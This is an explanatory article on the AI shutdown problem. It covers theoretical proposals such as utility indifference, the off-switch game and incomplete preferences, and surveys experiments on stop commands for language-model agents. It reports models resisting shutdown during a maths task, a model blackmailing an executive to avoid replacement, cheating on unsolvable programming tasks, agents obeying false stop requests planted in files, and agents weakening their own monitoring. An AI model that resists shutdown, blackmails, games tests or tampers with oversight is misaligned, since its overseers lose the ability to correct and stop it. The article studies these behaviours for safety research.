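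They solved this by recording the stop as a *truncation*, meaning that the data end there but the task doesn't. The update still includes the estimated value of the next state. If that state is worth 50 points and γ is 0.9, the last action gets credit for 45 future points. If the software instead records the stop as the end of the task, the action gets no future credit, which has the same effect as an unintended 45-point penalty.

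Pronovost and colleagues also tested a case in which designers do want an agent to avoid interventions. The supervisor stopped the lander whenever it came down too fast near the ground. An agent that learned only from these stops avoided them by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

The same problem could arise with a language-model agent. If someone stops it halfway through a coding task during training and the software scores the task as a failure, training will make the actions that led to the stop less likely. It will also reinforce any actions that happened to prevent a stop in other attempts. The equivalent of a truncation would be to credit the agent with the score it would probably have earned, but this requires a good estimate of how the unfinished task would have ended. Orseau and Armstrong's proofs are little reassurance here, because they assume that the agent returns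 to every state repeatedly, and a language model rarely receives exactly the same text twice.

Some evidence suggests that training affects what language models say about shutdown. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human feedback. But the models were answering questionnaires, and they could have picked up the preference from human writing or from answers that people rated highly, without ever being interrupted.

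## Can rewards make an agent accept being shut down?

Orseau and Armstrong's method keeps a learner from drawing the wrong lesson from past interruptions, but an agent that plans ahead may resist even the first one. Suppose the points robot earns 10 points if it works all day and 4 if its supervisor shuts it down at noon, which happens on 30% of days. It can disable the stop button in the morning, but it loses one point because of the time this takes.

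If the robot leaves the button alone, its expected return is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. If it disables the button, it gets 10 − 1 = 9, so a robot that maximises its return will disable the button. The lost deliveries are enough to cause this, even if the robot has no fear of shutdown.

The designers could add a penalty of one point for disabling the button. The robot would then get 8 for disabling it and 8.2 for leaving it alone, so it would comply. But if the deliveries become ten times as valuable, a full day is worth 100 and a half day 40. Leaving the button alone is now worth 82 and disabling it 100 − 1 − 1 = 98, so the penalty no longer works. In general, the robot disables the button if

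probability of a press × (value of continuing − value of shutdown) > cost of disabling + penalty

The left side has risen from 1.8 to 18, so the penalty would have to exceed 17. A penalty large enough for every possible task would work like a strict priority and have the drawbacks of very large penalties.

The problem doesn't depend on these particular numbers. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a theorem by Thornley about an agent that can prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, cause it to be pressed or leave it alone. The agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects without one, and reliably cause the press if it prefers what it expects after one. Most of the theorem's six assumptions are standard conditions of consistent choice, but one is that the agent cares only about what happens as a result of tampering with the button, not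 about whether it has tampered.

A penalty for tampering would make that last assumption false, but it covers only the kinds of tampering that the designers describe. The robot might leave the button intact and persuade the supervisor to skip the noon inspection. Soares and colleagues object that penalties for deception and for blocking the button give an agent a reason to search for methods that the definitions miss, and they consider such a search dangerous even if it is likely to fail. They compare these penalties to a cooling element installed to compete with the heating coil in a toaster that burns bread.

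### Paying the robot to stop

The designers could instead give the robot extra points to make up for those it loses when somebody shuts it down. Adding 6 points raises the value of shutdown from 4 to 10, the same as a full day's work. If the compensation is too large, the robot will try to get itself shut down. The table assumes that the robot can also make somebody press the button, which takes one point off its score.

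| Payment on shutdown | Leaves the button alone | Disables the button | Makes somebody press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2 | 9 | 3 |
| 6 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 8 | 10.6 | 9 | 11 |

With a reward of 6, the robot gains nothing by changing the chance of a press, so it uses no resources trying to. With a reward of 8, it does best by causing a press, and Soares and colleagues warn that it might do so through deliberate harm.

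In this example, any compensating reward between about 2.7 and 7.4 works, not just 6, because the robot loses a point if it interferes with the button. If it lost only a tenth of a point, the reward would have to be between about 5.7 and 6.1. A more capable robot will probably find ways to interfere that lose it fewer points, so the designers would have less room for error when mistakes matter more.

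*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024), by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, defends giving an agent the goal of being shut down and making useful work the means of achieving it. If the agent learned to escape its designers' control, it could press its own off button and stop. Goldstein and Robinson think the danger of the agent manipulating people into shutting it down is less serious than Soares and colleagues suggest. But the safeguard only works if the agent finds it easier to reach the button than to frighten somebody into pressing it.

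### Keeping the payment exact

A fixed payment soon becomes wrong. If a rush order raises the value of a full day to 15, the payment has to rise to 11. A method called utility indifference adjusts the payment automatically. Armstrong (2010) introduced it in *Utility indifference* with the example of a person who sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A very capable AI could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, so Armstrong wanted the AI to be indifferent to what the person did.

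In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the payment after an action is

expected return if nobody presses the button − expected return from shutdown if somebody does

The agent then expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. They proved that it won't give up any reward just to make a press more or less likely. Once somebody presses the button, the agent's actions no longer affect the compensating reward, so it does whatever its shutdown reward favours. Until then, it acts exactly like an agent that believes nobody will press the button.

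Soares and colleagues judge utility indifference by five criteria. The agent should obey the shutdown button, not prevent a press, not cause one, build only agents and subsystems that also obey, and otherwise pursue its ordinary goal. Utility indifference makes the agent obey the button, but it doesn't make the agent's subsystems obey, and it can still give the agent reasons to cause or prevent a press.

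The failure with subsystems occurs because the compensating reward makes up for whatever the robot would lose by being shut down, including any damage its subsystems would do. Suppose the robot writes software for a fleet of automatic carts, and adding code that lets the stop button halt them would lower its score by 0.1 points. With the code, a full day is worth 9.9 and shutdown 4, so the compensating reward is 5.9. Without the code, a full day is worth 10, but after shutdown the carts keep rolling and do damage worth −1,000. The compensating reward becomes 1,010, and the total is 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. The robot therefore leaves out the code to gain 0.1 points.

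The method can also make an agent try to get its shutdown button pressed after bad luck. Suppose an agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected return without a press is then 10, and the compensating reward brings the return after a press up to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, although the arm doesn't affect the coin. If an existing arm pressed the button after heads, the agent would remove it.

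Soares and colleagues thought the coin problem might be solved if the agent considered what its action causes, instead of what it would learn from finding the button unpressed. They thought the subsystem problem was harder. Armstrong's version avoids it, but makes the agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles. An agent that protected its shutdown mechanism above all else would be no better, since it might spend all its time checking that it could still be shut down.

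### A robot that doesn't know what people want

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed giving a robot an incentive to keep its off switch working. In their *off-switch game*, the robot tries to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately and disable the switch, turn itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

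Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the manager wants it to move a stack of boxes. Moving them is worth 10 if the manager wants them moved and −10 if not. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and turning itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the manager always decides correctly, it moves the boxes only when it should, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does better by letting the manager decide whether to switch it off, because the manager knows whether the boxes should be moved.

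This advantage shrinks if the manager makes mistakes. If the manager is wrong with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so it beats acting immediately only if e is below 40%. A robot that is 95% sure the manager wants the boxes moved gets 9 by acting immediately and 9.5 − 10e by waiting, so waiting is better only if e is below 5%. A confident robot therefore defers only to very reliable people. According to *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025), Garber and colleagues found that giving the person more information can make the robot less willing to wait, because the robot's decision to wait also gives the person information.

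Thorstad uses a similar idea to argue that Thornley's theorem doesn't show that agents would resist shutdown when it matters most. The theorem describes what an agent wants before anyone asks it to stop. A dog with something disgusting in its mouth wants to eat it, but may still prefer to drop it once its owner tells it to. A request also gives the agent evidence that something is wrong. Suppose the warehouse robot concludes from an urgent request that continuing has a 10% chance of causing an accident worth −100. Continuing is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so shutdown, which is worth 4, is better.

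Thorstad considers agents whose actions would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. He argues that anyone who expects such an agent to ignore an emphatic warning must explain why it would care so little about people. He accepts that an agent indifferent to human wishes would ignore such a warning, but says that Thornley's argument doesn't establish that future agents will be indifferent.

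This is a fair criticism of the theorem as a forecast. But designers need a stop button most when they have given an agent the wrong goal, and in that case a request to shut down may not persuade it. The points robot counts deliveries and collisions, so the manager's alarm affects its choices only as evidence about those. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent whose goal is to maximise people's internal satisfaction, but which doesn't yet know what satisfies them. It might learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because its designers' objections don't make it doubt the goal.

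### An agent that doesn't compare long and short lives

Thornley's solution is to give the agent *incomplete preferences*, which don't rank every pair of outcomes. A *trajectory* is one possible course of events up to the agent's shutdown. The agent should have preferences between trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. In practice, the agent chooses at random when it has no preference.

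Lacking a preference between two outcomes is different from being indifferent between them. An agent that is indifferent between two outcomes worth 10 points each will choose the first if its value rises to 11. A POST agent would still choose at random between a half day worth 4 points and a full day worth 10, or 100. Multiplying the value of deliveries by ten, which made the penalty ineffective, therefore doesn't change how a POST agent chooses between a half day and a full day.

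Agents usually can't choose exactly when they will stop, but they can change the probabilities of different stopping times. Thornley proved that POST and some further conditions imply *neutrality*, meaning that the agent never sacrifices anything to change those probabilities. *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a post about experiments on the proposal, gives the example of an agent writing a speech for a mayor. The agent can make a late shutdown more likely, but only by doing work that lowers the quality of the speech.

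| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 60% chance, scores 4 | 40% chance, scores 9 | 6.0 |
| Influence shutdown | 30% chance, scores 3 | 70% chance, scores 8 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score will influence the shutdown, but a neutral agent won't, because it would lose a point by doing so whether shutdown came early or late. The warehouse robot would leave its button alone for the same reason.

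To train for POST, the designers run the agent repeatedly through the same situation and reduce its reward if it keeps choosing the same length. The reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the current run, a is how many times the agent chose the same length in earlier runs, and k is the number of possible lengths. The constant λ is below 1, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the chosen length. Dividing by m gives the best short run and the best long run the same starting reward of 1.

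Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long one ten times in a row. Another perfect long run earns 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, while a perfect short run earns about 1.69. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate. It does best by choosing each length half the time and collecting as much as it can in each run.

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) first tested this reward on simple agents in a single small grid. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) then trained neural-network agents on many grids and tested them on new ones. Each grid had a button that delayed shutdown, so agents could choose a shorter or longer run. On a neutrality scale where 1 meant choosing evenly between the two lengths, agents with an ordinary reward scored 0 and agents with the new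 reward scored about 0.75. The new agents also collected a larger share of the coins available for the length they chose, 74% compared with 64–67%. But ordinary agents did better on the training grids, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choices kept the new agents from relying too much on particular layouts.

In its later experiments, *Towards Shutdownable Agents* trained two small language models on choices between definite lengths, then tested them on 500 uncertain choices like the one about the speech.

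| | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Questions where influencing was the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 0.62 | 59% |
| Qwen, after training | 0.30 | 1% |
| Llama, before training | 0.42 | 53% |
| Llama, after training | 0.23 | 0% |

Encouragingly, the effect carried over to a kind of choice that the models had not met in training, but a 30% chance of interfering is far too high for a real stop button. The trained Llama model also became less likely to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every length, so it had partly learned to avoid the option itself. In an earlier test, a smaller Llama model chose to influence a human overseer to avoid shutdown 91% of the time before training and 47% after. In all these tests, the models picked from written options and did not have to carry out a long task.

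Thorstad objects that POST can make agents much less useful. An agent that can reach a valuable coin only by extending its run should usually extend it, but a POST agent does so only half the time. The loss grows without limit as the coin becomes more valuable. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness leaves out this loss because it compares the agent only with the best it could do in a run of the same length. They acknowledge the difference and plan to test usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley expects neutral agents to be useful because they act as if they can't change how long they will run. Such an agent would still start a five-hour job if it expected to run for five hours.

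Neutrality also gives an agent no reason to maintain its shutdown button. Repairing a broken button would take effort and make an early shutdown more likely, so a neutral agent would leave it broken unless the designers rewarded the repair separately. The agent would therefore fail the corrigibility requirement about broken safety measures.

### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi argues that the trouble comes from putting everything into a single reward. His impossibility result concerns agents that maximise the discounted sum of one reward, in environments with three features. The agent can turn itself off, after which its reward is 0 forever. It can rewire its reward so that it always receives more than twice the highest ordinary reward. And some states that people consider catastrophic carry a positive reward. He concludes that no single reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues'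 criteria in every such environment.

The agent won't turn itself off while it expects more than 0 reward from continuing. If the highest ordinary reward is 1, the rewired reward is 2.1 and γ is 0.9, rewiring is worth 2.1/(1 − 0.9) = 21, while ordinary rewards are worth at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. In the proof, a large reward can then be reached only through a catastrophic state, so the best policy goes through that state.

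The result depends heavily on these assumptions. Because shutdown always gives a reward of 0, the result doesn't cover agents that are rewarded for shutting down, such as with the reward of 6. The model also doesn't include anyone pressing a button, and an agent that won't turn itself off might still let somebody else do it. The argument about rewiring also assumes that the agent judges a plan by the rewards it will receive afterwards. An agent that judged plans by its current goal might see no benefit in rewiring, just as somebody who wants to win at chess gains nothing by writing "I won" on the scoresheet.

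Nayebi's alternative gives the agent five separate scores, weighted so that higher-ranked ones dominate. The example weights below satisfy his conditions when the task is worth between −10 and 10 and the smallest irreversible effect scores −0.5.

| Goal | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a person's approval | 1 or −1 | 73 |
| Keep the off switch working | −1 to 0 | 43 |
| Tell the truth | 1 or −1 | 42 |
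| Avoid irreversible effects | −1 to 0 | 41 |
| Do the task | −10 to 10 | 1 |

If the agent acts without approval, its first score falls from 1 to −1 and it loses 2 × 73 = 146 points. It can gain at most 145 points from the other scores: 84 for truthfulness, 41 for avoiding irreversible effects and 20 for the task. It therefore always waits, even if the person is unreliable, which is an advantage over the off-switch game. But the agent will also wait for and obey a person who approves everything, so Nayebi has to assume an attentive supervisor to show that people benefit.

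The agent obeys because the designers reward waiting and know the most the task can be worth. Keeping the five scores separate isn't what makes it obey, since it still adds them into one number. If the task could be worth 100, the possible gain would be 325 and the guarantee would fail, just as the one-point penalty failed when the deliveries became more valuable. Designers could prevent this by capping the task score.

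The guarantee is weaker for an agent that acts many times, because disobeying once might let it earn more later. Increasing the weight on waiting helps only if the discount factor γ, which sets how much later rewards count, is below a half. Adding one point to this weight makes the agent lose 2 more points by disobeying now, but when γ is 0.9 it also raises the later rewards at stake by up to 18. We therefore can't prove that such an agent will obey by increasing the weight, though it may still obey. Nayebi suggests limiting the size of the rewards when γ is higher.

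### Handing control to a mentor

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) combine a changed reward with an interrupt. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but it initially believes rewards could be as low as −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of high rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and, as far as it knows, could lose a great deal.

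When the agent's best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor takes over. The mentor can be a human operator or a program that the designers trust. If the agent thinks there is a probability q of getting −L from now on, its expected value is at most

1 − (L + 1) × q

With L at 999, a one-in-500 chance is therefore enough for the agent to hand control to the mentor. The estimate acts as an alarm, and the mentor's actions are the response. This alarm relies on the agent's own values, but the designers deliberately made those values pessimistic about anything unfamiliar.

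The mentor also takes over at random so that the agent can learn from it. The probability of this falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. They also proved that if L is large enough, the agent never causes a given kind of event until a mentor has caused it. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that can recognise the event.

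This may cover tampering with a stop button, since it is probably fairly simple to recognise that the agent has disabled its button. If no mentor ever disables the button, an agent with a large enough L won't either. Whether the agent accepts shutdown then depends largely on the mentor, which can shut the agent down once the mentor has control.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge several limits. No computer can run the ideal agent, and they have not tested an approximation. The agent avoids new successes as well as new disasters, so it may never achieve something that its mentors can't. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and the mentor might be unable to stop it. Utility indifference has the same weakness, as the example of the robot with the carts showed.

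### Can a hard-wired brake avoid the problem?

The braking robot stops when its detector fires, whatever its reward. If it can't reach the connection between the detector and the motors, or can't work out that the connection exists, the designers don't need to adjust its rewards. For simple machines this is probably the best solution.

A capable planner can avoid triggering a brake without tampering with it. Suppose the robot plans its routes to maximise its return, the brake halts it on 30% of trips down an aisle, and each halt reduces its return by six points. By taking another route, the robot loses one point but avoids an average loss of 1.8. If the other route has no people on it, this is what the designers want. But the robot would also choose a route where people walk behind shelves that hide them from the detector, for the same reason. Unless its reward also counts the danger to people,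 it compares the two routes only by their halts and delivery times.

The agent in Road Runner found a gap in its blocker by trial and error, but a planner with a good model of the detector could find a gap before ever setting it off. If the button is well protected, the planner may instead target the person who presses it, as in Armstrong's detonator example.

Designers could remove the motive by having the planner ignore the brake, much as off-policy learning can ignore past interruptions. The robot would plan each trip as if nothing could halt it, so it would see no benefit in avoiding the detector. Ebtekar and Cohen describe how an agent that plans as if its shutdown button does nothing might still resist shutdown. The agent may learn that its operators expect the button to work and would scrap an agent that kept going. It would then pretend to shut down when they pressed the button. Since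 pretending would reduce its reward, it might also try to persuade the operators not to press the button, or gain enough power that it no longer had to pretend.

A brake that physically cuts the motors would stop this robot whether or not it was pretending, but it would not stop the carts the robot had programmed or a copy of its software running on another machine.

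## How do current language-model agents respond to stop commands?

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one fragment at a time. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a program, often called a *harness*, that carries out the commands the model writes, adds the results to the text and runs the model again. Suppose such an agent is repairing the warehouse's stock-control software, and the manager wants it to stop.

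When the manager types "stop now", the harness adds these words to the text, and the model then writes either a reply that ends the work or another command. What it writes also depends on the rest of the text, including the original instruction to repair the software. Developers can train the model to comply more often, which changes its policy, but the typed request still works only if the model writes a reply that ends the work. The manager can also make the harness stop running the model, or switch off the computer. Only a halt from outside the model is an interrupt like the robot's brake, because it takes effect whatever the model would have written next.

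Most shutdown experiments measure how models respond to a request or a warning. The results depend on the wording and the model's training, and they aren't evidence about whether a halt imposed from outside the model would work.

### A shutdown during a maths test

The best-known experiment comes from *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish. As Thorstad describes it, they asked thirteen leading models to solve a list of maths problems and to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next use of the command would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. *The Law of Stop* (2026) puts the total at over 100,000 trials.

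The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Schlatter and colleagues then told the models in the user's message to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task, but in only 2% when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

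*The Law of Stop* reports that models resisted shutdown up to 97% of the time, even when explicitly instructed to allow it. The position of the instruction may explain why this figure is so much higher than 72%. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, notes that models in the original experiment resisted more when the instruction was in the *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

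### Did the models misunderstand?

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stricter measure. The model counted as complying only if it ran the command immediately after the warning. Saving its answers first counted as a failure, so the first figure below isn't comparable with the rates above. Each row comes from 1,000 runs.

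| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Solve the maths problems | 7% |
| The same, but allow a shutdown if one is announced | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown after the task | 100% |

With the clearer instructions, o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini also complied in every run, 500 for each model. In a small replication by BlueDot, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with the original instructions and in none of 100 with the clearer ones. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and zero in 100 with a rate of up to about 3%.

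Google DeepMind's researchers concluded that the models had received conflicting instructions with no clear priority. When Gemini failed to comply, it wrote that it needed to finish the task or save its progress. In a third of these runs, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. Gemini did not resist when it was threatened with replacement, which is evidence against a strong drive to preserve itself.

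In the discussion below the post, one reader objected that a model may avoid shutdown because shutdown would stop it finishing its task. The same reasoning could lead a model to do many other harmful things. A clear instruction can override this reasoning in one case, but developers can't write an instruction for every case. One of the researchers agreed that the model had reasoned this way about its immediate task, but saw no evidence that it had a general tendency to preserve itself. Both readings fit the data, and on either one, a conflict between the task and the shutdown was enough to make the model resist.

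### Newer models

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models from American and Chinese companies. They took recordings of agents working on software, cut each one off at ten different points, inserted one of six requests to stop and recorded what the model did next. The requests included a plain "stop now", a notice that the task had been cancelled and a warning that the agent had nearly used up its text budget. Using 50 tasks from each of three collections, they ran 63,000 tests across the seven models.

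Each model could stop, postpone, refuse or ask the harness to check the request's digital signature, which only the trusted operator could produce. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one collection, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions. On the developers' sessions, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply 6.1% of the time, two others just under 2%, and the remaining four never. Every model received the same recordings and requests, so these differences come from the models and probably reflect their training.

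In the developers' sessions, 60.8% of the failures came after a signature check in which the harness confirmed that the request was genuine. One model verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it hadn't yet submitted its finished work.

Without the signature check, most models complied less often. But a model that stops for any message is easy to sabotage, so Biyani and colleagues also hid false stop requests in files and search results that the agent read while working. The table shows results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands.

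| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without | Obeyed a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

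The models that stopped most readily for genuine requests also tended to stop for false ones. The false requests were all worded as the same order from a human overseer, which models obeyed most often when it was genuine, so other wordings might have fooled fewer models. Even so, a suspicious model may have a good reason to carry on, and the signature check removes much of that reason. With the check, Fable 5's failure rate fell from 23% of tests to zero.

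In the tests without signatures, 77% of the non-compliant responses neither refused nor asked for a delay. The agent just continued, so a manager might not notice that the request had failed. A warning about the text budget could also have the opposite of its intended effect. In one test, the message told Kimi K3 to stop at once, but it responded that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

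These rates may be too low if models detect that they are in a test and behave better. Biyani and colleagues had two other models judge how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The developers' sessions averaged 0.79, about the same as the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. The two standard collections averaged about 0.95 and 0.98. The developers' sessions therefore look fairly realistic, at least to these judges, although the tested models may detect different clues.

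The experiment also couldn't detect whether an agent had prevented the stop request from being sent, so an agent that talked the manager out of stopping it would score as fully compliant. Because the harness blocked any further work on the standard tasks, a reply that ended the test doesn't show that a real process would have shut down.

### How worrying are the results?

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but gives four reasons why the maths experiment is weak evidence that future models would resist when their actions threatened a catastrophe. Continuing the maths test would have harmed nobody. The experiment used only one task. Once the instructions mentioned shutdown, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4, one of thirteen models. The DeepMind results suggest that even this resistance might disappear if people explained clearly what they wanted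 and why.

The later results are relevant to some of these objections. Biyani and colleagues used 150 tasks and sessions and found some non-compliance in every model, so the problem isn't confined to one model or one task. Grok 4.6, a successor to the model that resisted most in the maths test, was among the most compliant. Non-compliance rates with a signature check were mostly low, which supports Thorstad's view that clear and trustworthy requests usually work. None of the experiments tested a model whose work was about to cause a disaster, so they don't answer his first objection.

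When comparing a request with a brake, whether the wording affects the agent's response matters more than why it does. A manager who sees the agent deleting the wrong database will type whatever comes to mind, and may not say that the request outranks every other instruction. An agent that misunderstands the request could then do as much damage as one that deliberately resists it. Google DeepMind's researchers similarly treat the results as a warning about accidents more than about models with aims of their own.

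### Cutting off a model's reasoning

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when someone interrupts this reasoning on maths and programming problems. It uses models whose weights are public because companies generally don't let outsiders interrupt the reasoning of their commercial models.

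In one test, the software interrupted models by inserting the marker that ends their reasoning. The models could not refuse and had to start answering. Later interrupts generally led to more accurate answers. But after an early interrupt on hard problems, models often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could make it up to ten times as long as usual. On programming tasks, they did this in code comments. Because the same model was still running, it could continue reasoning after the interrupt, and a user who needed an immediate answer would still have had to wait.

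In another test, the software only sent the model a request to answer faster. This did little harm on easy problems. On harder ones, some models stopped reasoning almost immediately and answered wrongly, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. Wu and colleagues call this early stopping *panic*, though they define it only as ending the reasoning after using less than 1% of the remaining space.

They also gave models new information partway through, such as a correction that scores started at 1, not 0. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late. The models often questioned the correction in their reasoning and went back to the original problem, even though the system prompt had told them to expect updates. Adding a short note, written as if by the model, that the user had verified the update fixed this on easier maths problems but not on harder ones. Incorporating an update usually took less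 text than starting again, so interrupting a model can still be worthwhile.

Agents that act on websites have the same difficulty. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave six models 165 tasks, such as online shopping, and sent each agent a message 60% of the way through. The message added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of tasks within 30 further actions, and the weakest model, Mistral Large 3, completed about 23%. Most successes came within the first ten of those actions.

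Claude Haiku 4.5 took about as many actions with the added requirement as without it, but produced 44% more text. The increase was largest on tasks it failed both with and without the requirement, which means that much of the extra reasoning achieved nothing. Because the comparison agents never received the requirement, Zou and colleagues' success rates don't separate the difficulty of changing course from the difficulty of the task.

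These tests concern the response routine more than the stop itself. A model can accept an interruption and still handle what follows badly, like the robot that cuts its motors halfway up a ramp.

### Do emotion-like states work as alarms?

If language models had something like fear, it might interrupt them the way Simon thought emotions interrupt people. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports what Anthropic researchers found when they looked for emotions inside one of the company's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

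As a model processes each fragment of text, its network produces long lists of numbers. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They averaged the numbers for each emotion, then subtracted the average over all the emotions. The result is an *emotion vector*, a pattern that is stronger when the text involves that emotion. The pattern for "terrified" was stronger when a user reported taking 8,000 milligrams of a painkiller than when the user reported taking 1,000.

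The researchers could also use *steering*, their term for adding a vector to the network's activations while the model was running. In one test, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair.

| Change to the model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
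| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |

The researchers used an early version of the model because the finished one often recognised the test and so rarely resorted to blackmail. In a separate set of programming tasks that had no honest solution, the model cheated in about 5% of runs when they strongly suppressed "desperate" and about 70% when they strongly increased it. Increasing "desperate" sometimes led to cheating without any sign of emotion in the text, so a supervisor who read only the transcript could have missed the desperation.

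Steering the emotion vectors changes how likely the model is to choose one course over another, but an alarm would also have to suspend the model's current work and pass control to another routine. The vectors arise in the same network that does the work. Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of a threshold at which control passes to another routine, though their experiments weren't designed to look for one. The observed effect is closer to Shenhav's theory, in which feelings influence every choice, than to Sloman's alarm.

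Some of their examples look more like interrupts. When a user asked about an attached contract that wasn't there, the "surprised" vector rose sharply just as the model detected that it was missing. To find out whether this signal makes the model change course, researchers would have to suppress it at that moment and see whether the model carried on as if the contract existed. Steering throughout a task can't test this, because it changes the model's general tendencies rather than its response to a particular event.

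The states also don't seem to last the way a mood does. The vectors mainly track the emotion relevant to the current text, and a search for a lasting emotional state in the model's activity found nothing convincing. Earlier text remains available to the model, so a frightening message may continue to affect it without any persistent fear.

Other studies also find that emotion steering has effects. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found that it changed reasoning, safety and the behaviour of agents over several steps, and that steering more strongly towards an emotion didn't always produce more of the same effect. Anthropic's researchers saw this with anger, which increased blackmail at low strength. At high strength, the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations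 in Small Language Models* (2026) reports effects in all nine models tested, though the sizes of the effects can't easily be compared between models. None of this implies that the models feel anything, and Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, considers it debatable whether such results can teach us about biological brains.

Developers could build an alarm from these signals. A separate program could monitor the "desperate" vector and have the harness pause the agent whenever the vector's activation passed a threshold. But the vectors respond to any character's emotions, including the user's, so the alarm might go off when an agent read a message from a user facing eviction. Developers would need to test the threshold on ordinary conversations as well as on blackmail scenarios.

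### Stopping the agent from outside

In 2026 an international consensus on AI safety research, drawn up in Singapore by more than 100 contributors from companies, universities and government institutes, included guidance on managing AI agents. Under its principle of interruptibility, people must be able to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent must not be able to tamper with the means of doing so. Developers should build the stop mechanism outside the agent's *reasoning loop*, the cycle in which the model reads, decides and acts, so that stopping the agent doesn't depend on the model understanding the request, believing it or agreeing with it.

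This protection fails if the agent can reach the controls. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring, and said it was not sure why. An agent that maintains a company's software may need broad access to do its job, so developers have to deliberately exclude the stop mechanism from that access.

The guidance also calls for milder measures than a complete halt, such as slowing the agent down, pausing it or cutting it off from other systems. Organisations that use agents must decide how serious a problem has to be before each measure applies, much as a designer sets an alarm's threshold. A message from a trusted operator is still useful, because the operator may want the agent to finish a database update before it stops. If the agent doesn't comply within a few seconds, the harness can halt it.

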